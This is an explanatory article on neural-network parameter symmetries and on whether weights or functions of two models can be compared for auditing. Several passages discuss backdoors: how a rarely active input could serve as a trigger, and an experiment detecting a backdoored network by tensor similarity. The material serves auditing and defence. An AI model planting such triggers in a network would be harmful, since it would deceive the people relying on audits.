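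- **Duplicated units.** If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. For example, 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x) equals 1·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x).

Deleting or merging units would remove these cases, but some pairs of equal networks have no unit to spare. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair:

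f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

g(x, y) = ReLU(2 − x − y) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting g from f leaves (x + y − 2) + (−x − 1) + (−y − 1) + 4, which is zero for every x and y. Each hidden unit in g has the negatives of the incoming weights and bias of its counterpart in f, so the cosine between the two hidden layers is −1. Reordering and positive rescaling cannot turn f into g, because no unit in g is a positive multiple of a unit in f.

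The pair meets the conditions of a lemma by Grigsby and colleagues that rules out such pairs, so the lemma is false as stated. Grillo and Montúfar likewise find that Rolnick and Körding's conditions do not determine on which side of its boundary a unit in the last hidden layer is active. Their own proof adds a generic condition that determines the side. Such pairs are rare in networks with one hidden layer because the x and y terms must cancel exactly. Ramakrishnan proves that an arbitrarily small change to the weights of any such network can produce a network with no equivalents beyond those given by the known symmetries.

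With two hidden layers, the known symmetries can fail to explain equal function even without a coincidence in the weights. The second layer receives only the first layer's activations, which are never negative, so a second-layer unit with negative weights and a negative bias is always off. It stays off under small changes to its weights, so the network's function doesn't change.

Living units can have this freedom too. Compare

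ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(y) − 3)

Both give 2 at x = 3, y = 0, and they agree everywhere else too. The first-layer unit on the left switches on at x = 0, and the one on the right at x = −2. This difference never affects the output, because the outer unit stays off until x reaches at least 1. One can move the point where the first-layer unit switches on by changing one bias, then compensate by changing another. Rescaling cannot move that point, because it multiplies a unit's weights and bias by the same factor.

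Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe this mechanism and work out exactly when it and similar ones occur. They study networks with two hidden layers in which the first has at least two units and is no wider than the input. A generic network of this kind is not identifiable if and only if the signs in its second layer fit at least one of these patterns:

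- Some unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is always off.
- Some unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on, and part of its bias can move into the output bias.
- One first-layer unit has positive weights to every second-layer unit, while all the other weights and biases going into the second layer are negative. This is the pattern in the example above.

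Gegenfurtner and colleagues also bound the share of weight settings, within a ball around zero, that are identifiable. By their formulas, the share is 62–82% with three units in each hidden layer and at least 99% with ten in each, but only 90–95% with ten in the first and a hundred in the second. These are shares of volume, and training does not pick weights at random, so we cannot infer from them how often trained networks are identifiable.

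Neither first-layer unit in the example above is redundant. The function depends on x alone in some regions and on x − y in others, and a single unit could respond to only one weighted sum of x and y. Sussmann's theorem shows that minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if they are related by the known symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar prove that this is not true of deep ReLU networks. Whole regions of weight settings are minimal and still have a continuous family of equivalents that the known symmetries do not produce.

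Moving the switch is not a parameter symmetry, because it works only for networks with the right signs. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that reordering and positive rescaling are the only quasianalytic parameter symmetries for a broad class of fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks. Quasianalytic symmetries are smooth maps whose behaviour near one point determines them everywhere. The list of symmetries is therefore complete in this sense, but it does not account for every pair of networks that compute the same function.

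### Functional dimension

Grigsby and colleagues call equivalences beyond reordering and rescaling "hidden symmetries." One way to detect them is to calculate the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the function. It equals the rank of the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight, evaluated on a finite set of inputs chosen to make that rank as large as possible.

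The earlier example 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x) has six weights, but its functional dimension is four, because each of the two hidden units can be rescaled without changing the function, which removes one dimension per unit. In general, the functional dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has some setting of the weights that reaches this limit. If the functional dimension is lower at a particular setting, small changes to the weights can alter the function in fewer independent ways than rescaling alone would explain.

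Two networks with the same function can have different functional dimensions, as Grigsby and other co-authors showed in 2022. For example, the same architecture can compute 2·ReLU(x) in these two ways:

| Network | Functional dimension | Effect of a training example at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2·ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(1 − x) | 3 | Can change the zero weight, since ReLU(1 − x) = 2 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) | 2 | None, since both units are off |

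The two networks agree on every input now, but fine-tuning both on the same example can make them disagree after a single step.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of randomly initialised networks. Their results suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as networks get deeper, and rises towards one as the input and the layers get wider together.

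### Weights that agree only on the data

Far more settings of the weights are equivalent if they only have to agree on particular inputs. Suppose the top-left pixel is black, stored as 0, in every image used to train a classifier. The first-layer weights that multiply this pixel then have no effect on any training output, but changing them from 0 to 1,000 can change the output completely when the pixel is white. Someone planting a backdoor could use that pixel as the trigger.

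Zhao and colleagues call such changes data-dependent symmetries. They show that for the network W₂σ(W₁x) and a single input x, one can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix and then adjust W₂ to restore the output, as long as σ never returns a vector of zeros. This works because W₂ has to map only one new activation vector to the old output. A true parameter symmetry has to preserve the output for every x at once, which is why so few matrices qualify.

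Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions under which two ReLU networks that agree on a set of inputs must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, and therefore agree on all inputs. The agreement has to be exact. They cite a sequence of networks whose outputs get uniformly closer to zero while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero everywhere, so a network can compute almost the same function as this one even though any weights that produce its outputs are far from zero.

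### When a search finds no symmetry

If at least one of two networks is identifiable and an exhaustive search finds no reordering and rescaling that turns one into the other, their functions must differ. If neither is identifiable, they may still compute the same function. Ramakrishnan's f and g do, even though no reordering and rescaling turns one into the other.

Identifiability is difficult to check in deep networks, and examining two layers at a time is not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that there are networks in which each pair of neighbouring ReLU layers is identifiable but all three layers together are not. Most of these theorems concern fully connected networks, and Grillo and Montúfar say the classification of transformer symmetries has only started. Failing to find a symmetry between two language models therefore leaves open whether they compute the same function. To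 prove that they differ, an auditor needs an input on which their outputs differ by more than rounding can explain.

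## Can the symmetries be removed so that weights become comparable?

Reordering, rescaling and rotation make comparisons of weights unreliable, so researchers have tried to remove the effects of these symmetries. Some search for the symmetry that brings two networks closest together, some convert every network to a standard form, and others compare a quantity that the symmetries leave unchanged.

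### Weight matching

Take again two small networks that compute the same function:

Network A: f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x)

Network B: f(x) = 1·ReLU(3 − 3x) + 1·ReLU(2x)

We can write each hidden unit as a list of its incoming weight, its bias and its outgoing weight. A's units are (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 3), and B's are (−3, 3, 1) and (2, 0, 1). Weight matching reorders B's units to bring B as close as possible to A. Reordering doesn't change the sum of B's squared weights, so the closest order is the one with the largest dot product with A. In the stored order, the dot products of the paired units are −1 and 1, for a total of 0. Swapping B's units gives 4 and 9, for a total of 13, so weight matching swaps them.

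This is an assignment problem: given a score for every possible pair, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Standard algorithms solve it quickly, even for large layers. Deep networks are harder, because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights that go into the next. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, wrote the full problem as a sum. If the two networks have weight matrices A₁ to A_L and B₁ to B_L, and the matrix P₁ reorders the first hidden layer, P₂ the second and so on, the task is to maximise

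⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨A_L, B_LP_{L−1}ᵀ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. They proved that this problem is NP-hard when there are more than two weight matrices, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Even guaranteeing an answer within a fixed factor of the best one is out of reach. Trying every order is hopeless too, since ResNet50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55,109 of them.

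Their practical method reorders one layer at a time. It holds the other layers fixed, solves an ordinary assignment problem for that layer, then moves on to another, and stops when no layer changes. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no data, but it can stop at an order that isn't the best.

Reordering also leaves the other symmetries in place. After the swap, the cosine between A and B rises from 0 to 0.66. Network C, the copy of A with one flipped sign that computes a different function, has a cosine of 0.875 with A, and reordering its units doesn't raise it. So matching weights by permutation alone still ranks C closer to A than B, even though B computes the same function as A.

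If a search reduces the distance to zero, the two networks compute the same function, because their weights are now identical and no step changed either function. This result is useful when an engineer has only reordered or rotated a vetted model. The search then also gives a mapping between the two models' coordinates, which an auditor can use to carry over findings about particular coordinates. An exact match is unrealistic for separately trained networks, so researchers need another way to judge how good a matching is.

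### The loss barrier

The usual test blends the two networks. The loss, written L, measures how badly a network does on a dataset. Starting from weights θ_A, one moves in a straight line to θ_B and records the loss of every network along the way. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the two ends:

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

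Two networks with similar losses and a barrier of about zero are linearly mode connected.

If the symmetries remain, blending two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. Averaging the stored weights of A and B gives 1.5·ReLU(1.5 − x) + 2·ReLU(0.5x + 0.5), which returns 3 at x = 2, where both A and B return 4. If one first undoes both the swap and the rescaling, B's weights become A's and every blend is A.

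Ainsworth and colleagues used the barrier to test a 2021 conjecture by Rahim Entezari and colleagues that, for most networks produced by ordinary training, some reordering of the units removes the barrier between them. Weight matching removed it on handwritten digits and cut it by 67% on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the barrier remained between networks of ordinary width and shrank to zero only as the networks got wider. According to *BUMP* (2026), the method needed networks that used layer normalization and were 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline, although later work extended the result to other kinds of normalization.

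Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training does not produce them. They point out that failing to find a suitable reordering is weak evidence that none exists, because so many orders remain untried.

### Matching transformers

A transformer has more symmetries than reordering, and Theus and colleagues search over several of them. They begin with the rotation of the residual stream. Let R_A and R_B collect the weights in each model that read from the stream or write to it, arranged so that a rotation Q of the stream turns R_B into R_BQ. The task is to find the Q that makes ‖R_A − R_BQ‖ as small as possible, where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Expanding the square gives

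‖R_A − R_BQ‖² = ‖R_A‖² + ‖R_B‖² − 2⟨R_A, R_BQ⟩

Only the last term depends on Q, and it contains the dot product of Q with R_BᵀR_A. Like any matrix, R_BᵀR_A can be written as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, UΣVᵀ. The best Q is UVᵀ, the two rotations without the stretch. Finding this Q is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and unlike the search over orders, it has an exact solution.

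Theus and colleagues next match the attention heads by comparing the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O for every pair of heads and then solving an assignment problem. They use these products because the symmetries inside a head cancel in them. They match the feed-forward units by solving another assignment problem.

The second method, learned matching, starts from the solution found using weights alone and then refines it with data. It repeatedly blends the two models in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the blend's loss on real examples, and adjusts the symmetry transformations by gradient descent to reduce that loss. The adjusted transformations are still symmetries, so neither original model's function changes.

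They tested the methods on small vision transformers and two small GPT-2-style models, all trained from scratch. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching units by their activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
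| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Only learned matching, which needs data from the task, reaches a barrier of zero. Matching that uses the weights alone leaves a substantial barrier. For the language models, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, so a barrier of 0.41 means that this probability is typically about a third lower in the worst blend. A barrier of 1.57 means that it typically falls to about a fifth of its original value.

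Learned matching hardly changes the order of heads and units that weight matching found. Nearly all its gain comes from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream. Theus and colleagues hope that a better way of choosing the rotation could close much of the gap without data.

Results from larger models make that look difficult. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) tried the same methods on pairs of public models that had been trained separately. For Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, weight matching lowered the barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04. For the version with 410 million weights, it raised the barrier from 4.99 to 5.65. Learned matching lowered the two barriers to 0.39 and 0.57.

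Li and Shen then improved the search by transforming both models instead of one, which gave barriers of 0.18 and 0.37. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights but was notably higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model. They suggest that the barrier depends on training data, starting weights and the course of training as well as size.

For Pythia-160M, transforming both models reduced the barrier to 0.18, compared with 0.27 for the best result from transforming only one. Any solution found by transforming both models could also be reached by transforming just one, so a measured barrier depends partly on how well the search went. A high barrier may only mean that the search missed a better solution.

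### Why a zero barrier does not show equal functions

Two networks can have a low barrier between them and still compute different functions. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, and the only test example is the input 1 with the correct answer 0. Under squared error, the loss is w². The models w = 1 and w = −1 both have a loss of 1, and every model between them has a lower loss. The barrier is therefore zero, even though the first model returns its input unchanged and the second flips its sign.

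Two networks can have the same loss or the same accuracy and still give different answers on individual inputs. Equal loss also gives no information about their answers on inputs outside the dataset, such as those with a backdoor trigger.

An experiment by Ainsworth and colleagues shows that two networks can still differ after their weights are matched. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, so that one network saw 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the rest, while the other saw the reverse. After weight matching, a blend of the two networks' weights had a lower test loss than either network. If matching had made the weights identical, every blend would have been the same network with the same loss. The lower loss means that the blend computed a different function from either network and combined what the two had learned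 separately.

Very wide networks can be connected without any matching. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes an explanation in which the two networks' layers operate in directions that barely interfere with each other. The blend then behaves increasingly like an ensemble, which averages the answers of two models. An ensemble can work well when its models give different answers, so a blend that works well is not evidence that the two networks give the same answers.

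A zero barrier therefore shows only that a line of low-loss networks joins two networks, for one dataset and one measure of loss. That is useful for merging models, which is the aim of most of this research, but it isn't enough to transfer a safety finding from one network to the other.

### Putting each network into a standard form

Weight matching always needs a second network to match against. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) matches every network in a collection to one reference network, then trains a generator of new weights on the collection. A canonical form would not need a reference network. It is a rule that picks one representative from each family of equivalent networks, so equivalent networks end up with identical weights.

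The rescaling symmetry of a ReLU layer is easy to remove by dividing each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. In the example, B's unit (2, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 2), and (−3, 3, 1) becomes (−1, 1, 3), which are A's units. Sorting the units by bias then gives A and B the same list, while network C remains at a distance of 2 from A. In this canonical form, B is closer to A than C is, whereas permutation alone wrongly ranked C closer.

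Sorting, though, can turn a small change in the weights into a large distance. Suppose two normalised units are sorted by bias, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and biases 0.500 and 0.501. If one training step moves the first bias to 0.502, the order flips. Comparing the sorted lists from before and after the step then pairs (1, 0) with (0, 1) in both positions, so a change of 0.002 in one bias produces a distance of about 2.

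No sorting rule can avoid sudden swaps if units have two or more inputs. Suppose two units have opposite incoming weights, the same bias and the same outgoing weights. If the incoming weights of both units rotate gradually through half a circle, each unit ends up with the weights the other started with. The network then contains the same two sets of weights as before, so the rule must put the same set first. But that set now belongs to the other unit, so the rule must have swapped the units at some point during the rotation, even though the weights changed only gradually.

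Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, reviews several sorting rules and finds this instability in all of them. He proposes describing each unit by its activation region instead, which is the set of inputs for which the unit is on. For a normalised ReLU unit, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a small change in the weights shifts or tilts that boundary only a little.

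The calculation has four steps:

1. Normalise the units as above and choose a sample of inputs.
2. Record which inputs switch each unit on.
3. For every pair of units, one from each network, take the inputs that switch on at least one of the two and find the fraction that switch on only one. This is the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical regions and 1 for regions with no overlap.
4. Solve an assignment problem to pair the units as cheaply as possible, and average the distances of the pairs.

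Kutomanov presents the method as a canonical form, but the final score comes from matching units. Matching helps with stability, because if every Jaccard distance changes by at most 0.01, the lowest possible average also changes by at most 0.01, even if some units change partners. Units that are rarely on are still sensitive to small weight changes. If a unit responds to two inputs in the sample and a tiny weight change turns it off for one of them, its region moves by a Jaccard distance of 0.5.

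Kutomanov's experiment used two networks, each with 32 hidden units, trained to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Both reached about 99% accuracy. The distance between their hidden layers was 0.1696 on 16,000 sample points, computed from short hashed summaries of the regions to save computing time. Kutomanov reads this as fairly high similarity. The listed distances for individual pairs average 0.18 but range from 0.004 to 0.83, so some units have no real counterpart. Using the full regions instead gave four of the 32 units different partners.

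The argument for stability is geometric, and the experiment doesn't test it by slightly changing a network's weights and measuring the distance again. The experiment also has only two inputs, so 16,000 points cover the input space densely. Kutomanov estimates from theory that a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 units would need one million to ten million samples.

Activation regions don't include the outgoing weights, which is a more serious problem for comparing functions. The networks ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x) have identical regions and a distance of zero, but opposite outputs. The score also depends on the sampled inputs, so it can miss a unit that responds only to a trigger absent from the sample. The method covers fully connected ReLU layers, so transformers would need a different construction. Even a perfect canonical form for reordering and rescaling would differ between some networks that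 compute the same function, because those two symmetries don't explain every such case.

### Tensor similarity

The comparison of attention heads by the product W_QW_Kᵀ avoided the symmetries inside the head without searching for them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend this idea to a whole network. To do so they replace the usual nonlinear functions with multiplication. Their basic component, a bilinear layer, is the gated feed-forward layer of a modern language model with the SiLU function removed:

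f(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

L and R each produce one number for every hidden unit, ⊙ multiplies the two numbers, and D combines the results into outputs. (A constant 1 added to x can take care of biases.)

Consider one output. If hidden unit h has rows L_h and R_h and outgoing weight D_h, the output is

Σ_h D_h(L_h·x)(R_h·x) = Σ_i Σ_j A_ij x_i x_j, where A_ij = Σ_h D_h L_hi R_hj

The table A already removes two symmetries. Reordering the hidden units only changes the order of the terms in the sum. Rescaling doesn't change A either, because doubling L_h and halving D_h, for example, leaves the product the same.

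One ambiguity is left. Exchanging L and R doesn't change the output, but it does exchange the rows and columns of A. To remove it, split A into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

S = ½(A + Aᵀ) and N = ½(A − Aᵀ)

The antisymmetric part N contributes N_ij x_i x_j + N_ji x_j x_i for each pair of inputs. Since N_ji = −N_ij, this sum is always zero, and N has no effect on the output. The function determines the symmetric part S, because S_ii is the coefficient of x_i² and 2S_ij is the coefficient of x_i x_j for i ≠ j. Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function if and only if they have the same S for every output.

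For example, a layer with one hidden unit can compute the product xy by taking x from L and y from R. A layer with two hidden units can compute it as ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². The layers have different numbers of units, so no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other, but both have S = (0, ½; ½, 0), with the rows separated by a semicolon. Comparing S identifies every case in which two single layers compute the same function, including cases like those that the known symmetries of ReLU networks don't explain.

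The collection of these tables, one for each output, is the layer's symmetric tensor. Tensor similarity is the cosine between two such tensors. A cosine equals 1 exactly when one list is a positive multiple of the other, which gives the guarantee

similarity of f and g = 1 if and only if f = λg for some λ > 0

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a weighted version of the dot product that has a further meaning. For one output of a layer without biases, with symmetric tables S and T for the two networks, it is

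2⟨S, T⟩ + (sum of S's diagonal) × (sum of T's diagonal)

This equals the average of f(x)g(x) when each input is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For xy compared with itself, the formula gives 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, which is the average of x²y². The score is therefore the cosine similarity of the two networks' outputs over these Gaussian inputs, and one can calculate it from the weights without sampling any inputs.

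For deeper networks the full tensor would be enormous, so they calculate the dot product layer by layer and symmetrise each layer separately. A score of 1 still shows that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale, but a low score no longer shows that their functions differ. Suppose one network computes x² and y² and then multiplies them, while another computes xy and then squares it. Both return x²y², but the layer-by-layer formula for bilinear networks gives them a similarity of 0, because x² and y² have no overlap with xy in the first layer.

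### What tensor similarity detected

The network in the backdoor experiment on house numbers had a single bilinear layer without biases, so the exact guarantee applies. The table adds tensor similarity to the earlier comparison of weights and outputs. A larger gap means a clearer separation between copies from before and after the backdoor.

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
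| Cosine of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" alone | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity separated the two stages better than the weights or the clean outputs did, without using the trigger or any images. The figure of 0.43 is harder to use, because an auditor wouldn't know in advance to look at "9". Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge this in a forum post about the method. They say an auditor could calculate which outputs account for the change, and that this would point mostly to "9" and to a lesser extent to "4".

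The cosine of the weights did fairly well here because all the copies came from one continuing training run, which doesn't arbitrarily reshuffle the units. It did worse in a second test, where a network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then one new digit at a time up to 9. The network then trained further on all ten digits as a control, then on a set without 9, and finally on all ten again. The tensor for the output "9" separated the stages without that digit from those with it, and correctly grouped the control with the latter. The weights showed a much weaker and more ambiguous pattern. The control matters because further training alone also changes weights, and a useful measure has to distinguish that from a change in what the network can do.

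The largest network tested was a language model with two attention layers and about 2.9 million weights. Other measures distinguished only the earliest of its 101 saved copies from the rest, whereas tensor similarity showed several distinct phases of training. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not investigate what changed between those phases, and the similarity score alone cannot show this.

### Limits of the measure

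The main restriction is the architecture. The derivation fails for nearly all the models that companies now deploy, because they use ReLU, SiLU or softmax, which are not polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multilinear networks, which their method covers, perform about as well as ordinary ones. That doesn't help an auditor with an existing Llama or Qwen model, because the developer would have had to choose a multilinear architecture before training.

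The similarity score is also unaffected by multiplying a model's output scores by a positive factor, but this changes the probabilities that softmax produces. If one model gives two answers scores of 2 and 0, it chooses the second answer 12% of the time. A model with scores five times as large chooses it about 0.005% of the time. The two models have a similarity of exactly 1, but they pose very different risks if the second answer is harmful. The factor is easy to find by comparing the sizes of the tensors, which the calculation also produces.

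Real inputs are not Gaussian either. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained tiny networks to find the second-largest number, using nine kinds of input, and measured how well tensor similarity correlated with the similarity of the networks' outputs on the same kind of input. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight kinds. In the ninth, one of the four numbers was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61. The networks learned never to choose that number, so many of their weights had little effect on the output but still counted towards tensor similarity.

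Even with Gaussian inputs, a high average leaves room for large differences in rare cases. Compare these two functions of four inputs:

f(x) = x₁x₂ and g(x) = x₁x₂ + 0.1·x₃x₄

The similarity of f and g is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. At the input (1, 1, 10, 10), f returns 1 and g returns 11. Gaussian inputs almost never reach 10, so such cases barely affect the average, but an attacker can choose them. The similarity score does not measure the largest difference between two functions within a given distance of zero, but for a single bilinear layer one could calculate it from the same symmetric tables.

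A commenter on the forum post raised almost the opposite worry, that for a language model, much of the measured difference might come from random strings of text that no user would ever type. The answer was that this is "a feature (not a bug)" and that one could change the weighting in the dot product to reflect a dataset of interest.

Which side is right depends on what the auditor wants to know. A backdoor trigger may well be a meaningless string, and a measure that ignored such strings would miss it. For someone who wants to know whether ordinary users will notice an update, differences on meaningless strings are mostly irrelevant. Gaussian inputs also include vectors that no string produces, so two models could score below 1 and still agree on every possible text. Changing the weighting would reduce that problem, but the score would then depend on a dataset again, and a trigger unlike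 anything in that dataset could go undetected.

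## If a fine-tuned model stays close in weights, does it stay close in function?

Weight matching is difficult for separately trained networks, because a coordinate in one need not correspond to the same coordinate in the other. Fine-tuning, however, changes existing weights in small steps, so each coordinate usually still corresponds to the same one in the original model. For two hidden units to swap places, training would have to move each unit's weight vector to where the other's started. If the two vectors are equally long and at right angles, that distance is about 1.4 times their length, far more than fine-tuning usually moves them.

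Sweeney checked this on pairs of public models by running the same text through both and matching their residual-stream coordinates so that the activations of matched coordinates vary together as closely as possible. The table shows how many coordinates were matched to the same-numbered coordinate in the other model.

| Models compared | Relationship | Coordinates paired with themselves |
|---|---|---|
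| Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Instruct version | Same base | 100% |
| TinyLlama v1.1 and its versions trained further on mathematics and code, or on Chinese | Same base | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version | Same base | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Child and parent | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Common ancestor | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2-1.5B | Separate pretraining | 0.2% |

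The last figure is about three of 1,536 coordinates, and a random pairing would get one right on average. For separately pretrained models, Sweeney also tried a looser criterion that accepted any partner for a coordinate, as long as several kinds of text gave the same one. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates met it.

Averaging weights shows the same thing. Sweeney fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on news topics and another on Yelp reviews, and a plain average of their weights still classified 91% of news stories correctly. Sweeney then applied a signed permutation to one of the two models, which leaves its function unchanged, and averaged the weights again. The new average classified 27% correctly, close to guessing among four topics.

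Symmetry is a minor obstacle when comparing models trained from the same base, unless someone has rotated or reordered one of them. The distance between their weights mostly measures what training changed. But training can change the computation even when the models' coordinates still correspond. Sweeney moved sentiment adapters between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version. An adapter trained on the Math version raised the base model's accuracy from 54.9% to 84.4%. An adapter trained on the base model raised the Math version's accuracy only from 63.0% to 65.4%, and refitting the correspondence between coordinates didn't improve that result.

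### How far can the output move?

A Lipschitz bound limits how much one quantity can change when another changes by a given amount. For a network's weights, the simplest such bound comes from following a change through the layers. Take a ReLU network with L layers and no biases:

f(x) = M_L ReLU(M_{L−1} … ReLU(M₁x))

The norm ‖M‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. Now change one matrix by an amount whose norm is δ. The layers before it can lengthen the input by at most the product of their norms, the change multiplies the result by at most δ, and the layers after it can stretch the difference by at most the product of theirs. If every norm is at most R before and after the update, and one changes the L layers one at a time, the total is

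‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · R^(L−1) · δ · ‖x‖

Suppose the input has length 1, R is 2 and δ is 0.001. With two layers, the output can move by at most 0.004. With 32 layers, the limit is about 69 million, which is too large to be useful.

The bound allows for such large changes in output because some networks do produce them. In a chain of 32 units that each multiply a positive input by 1.999, changing every factor to 2 raises the output for x = 1 by about 68 million. Trained networks are usually much less sensitive, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. The product of norms ignores those directions, so it has to allow for the worst case.

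Rescaling a unit can also make the bound far larger without changing the function. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) removes this problem by comparing paths instead of weights. A path runs from an input or a bias, through connected units, to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it.

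The earlier network 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x) has four paths. The path from x through the first unit has value 1 × 2 = 2, and the path from that unit's bias has value 0 × 2 = 0. The corresponding paths for the second unit have values −1 × 3 = −3 and 1 × 3 = 3. Doubling the first unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight keeps the value of its first path at 2 × 1 = 2. Rescaling therefore leaves the whole list, (2, 0, −3, 3), unchanged.

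Write Φ(f) and Φ(g) for the lists of two networks with the same architecture. Gonon and colleagues prove that if no weight is positive in one network and negative in the other, then for every input x

‖f(x) − g(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(f) − Φ(g)‖₁

Here ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value in x. Suppose fine-tuning changes the 3 in the example to 3.1. The list becomes (2, 0, −3.1, 3.1), so the path distance is 0.2, and the output can change by at most 0.2 for any x between −1 and 1. At x = −1 the output goes from 6 to 6.2, which is the largest change the bound allows.

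The condition on signs is necessary. The networks ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) each have a single path from x, and its value is 1 in both, since 1 × 1 = (−1) × (−1). The path distance between them is therefore zero, yet at x = 1 the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. Pruning, rounding and a small enough training step keep every sign. But fine-tuning a model with billions of weights, many of them close to zero, will almost certainly change the sign of some.

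Computing the distance is also harder for fine-tuning than for compression. A deep network has far too many paths to list, but the sum of their absolute values can be computed in one pass through the network. When no path gets larger in absolute value, as in pruning, the path distance is the difference between the two sums. Fine-tuning strengthens some paths and weakens others, so the difference between the sums is only a lower limit on the distance. An auditor needs an upper limit, and the one Gonon and colleagues provide includes the square of the network's width.

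The theorem covers ReLU networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections, but not attention, so it doesn't apply to today's language models. Where its conditions hold, a small path distance would guarantee similar outputs. But a small weight distance still guarantees very little in a deep network, because small changes in the weights can produce a large path distance. The chain of 32 units, for example, has a single path from its input, and the value of that path rises by the same 68 million.

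### A few weights can matter more than all the rest

In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight, which they called a super weight, can ruin a language model with billions of weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models, zeroing the weights that Yu's team had identified. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

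| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

These edits would barely show up in a weight-space comparison. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83. If its 1.28 billion weights had a typical size of 0.02, deleting two weights of 0.83 would leave a cosine similarity of about 0.999999 between the original and edited weights.

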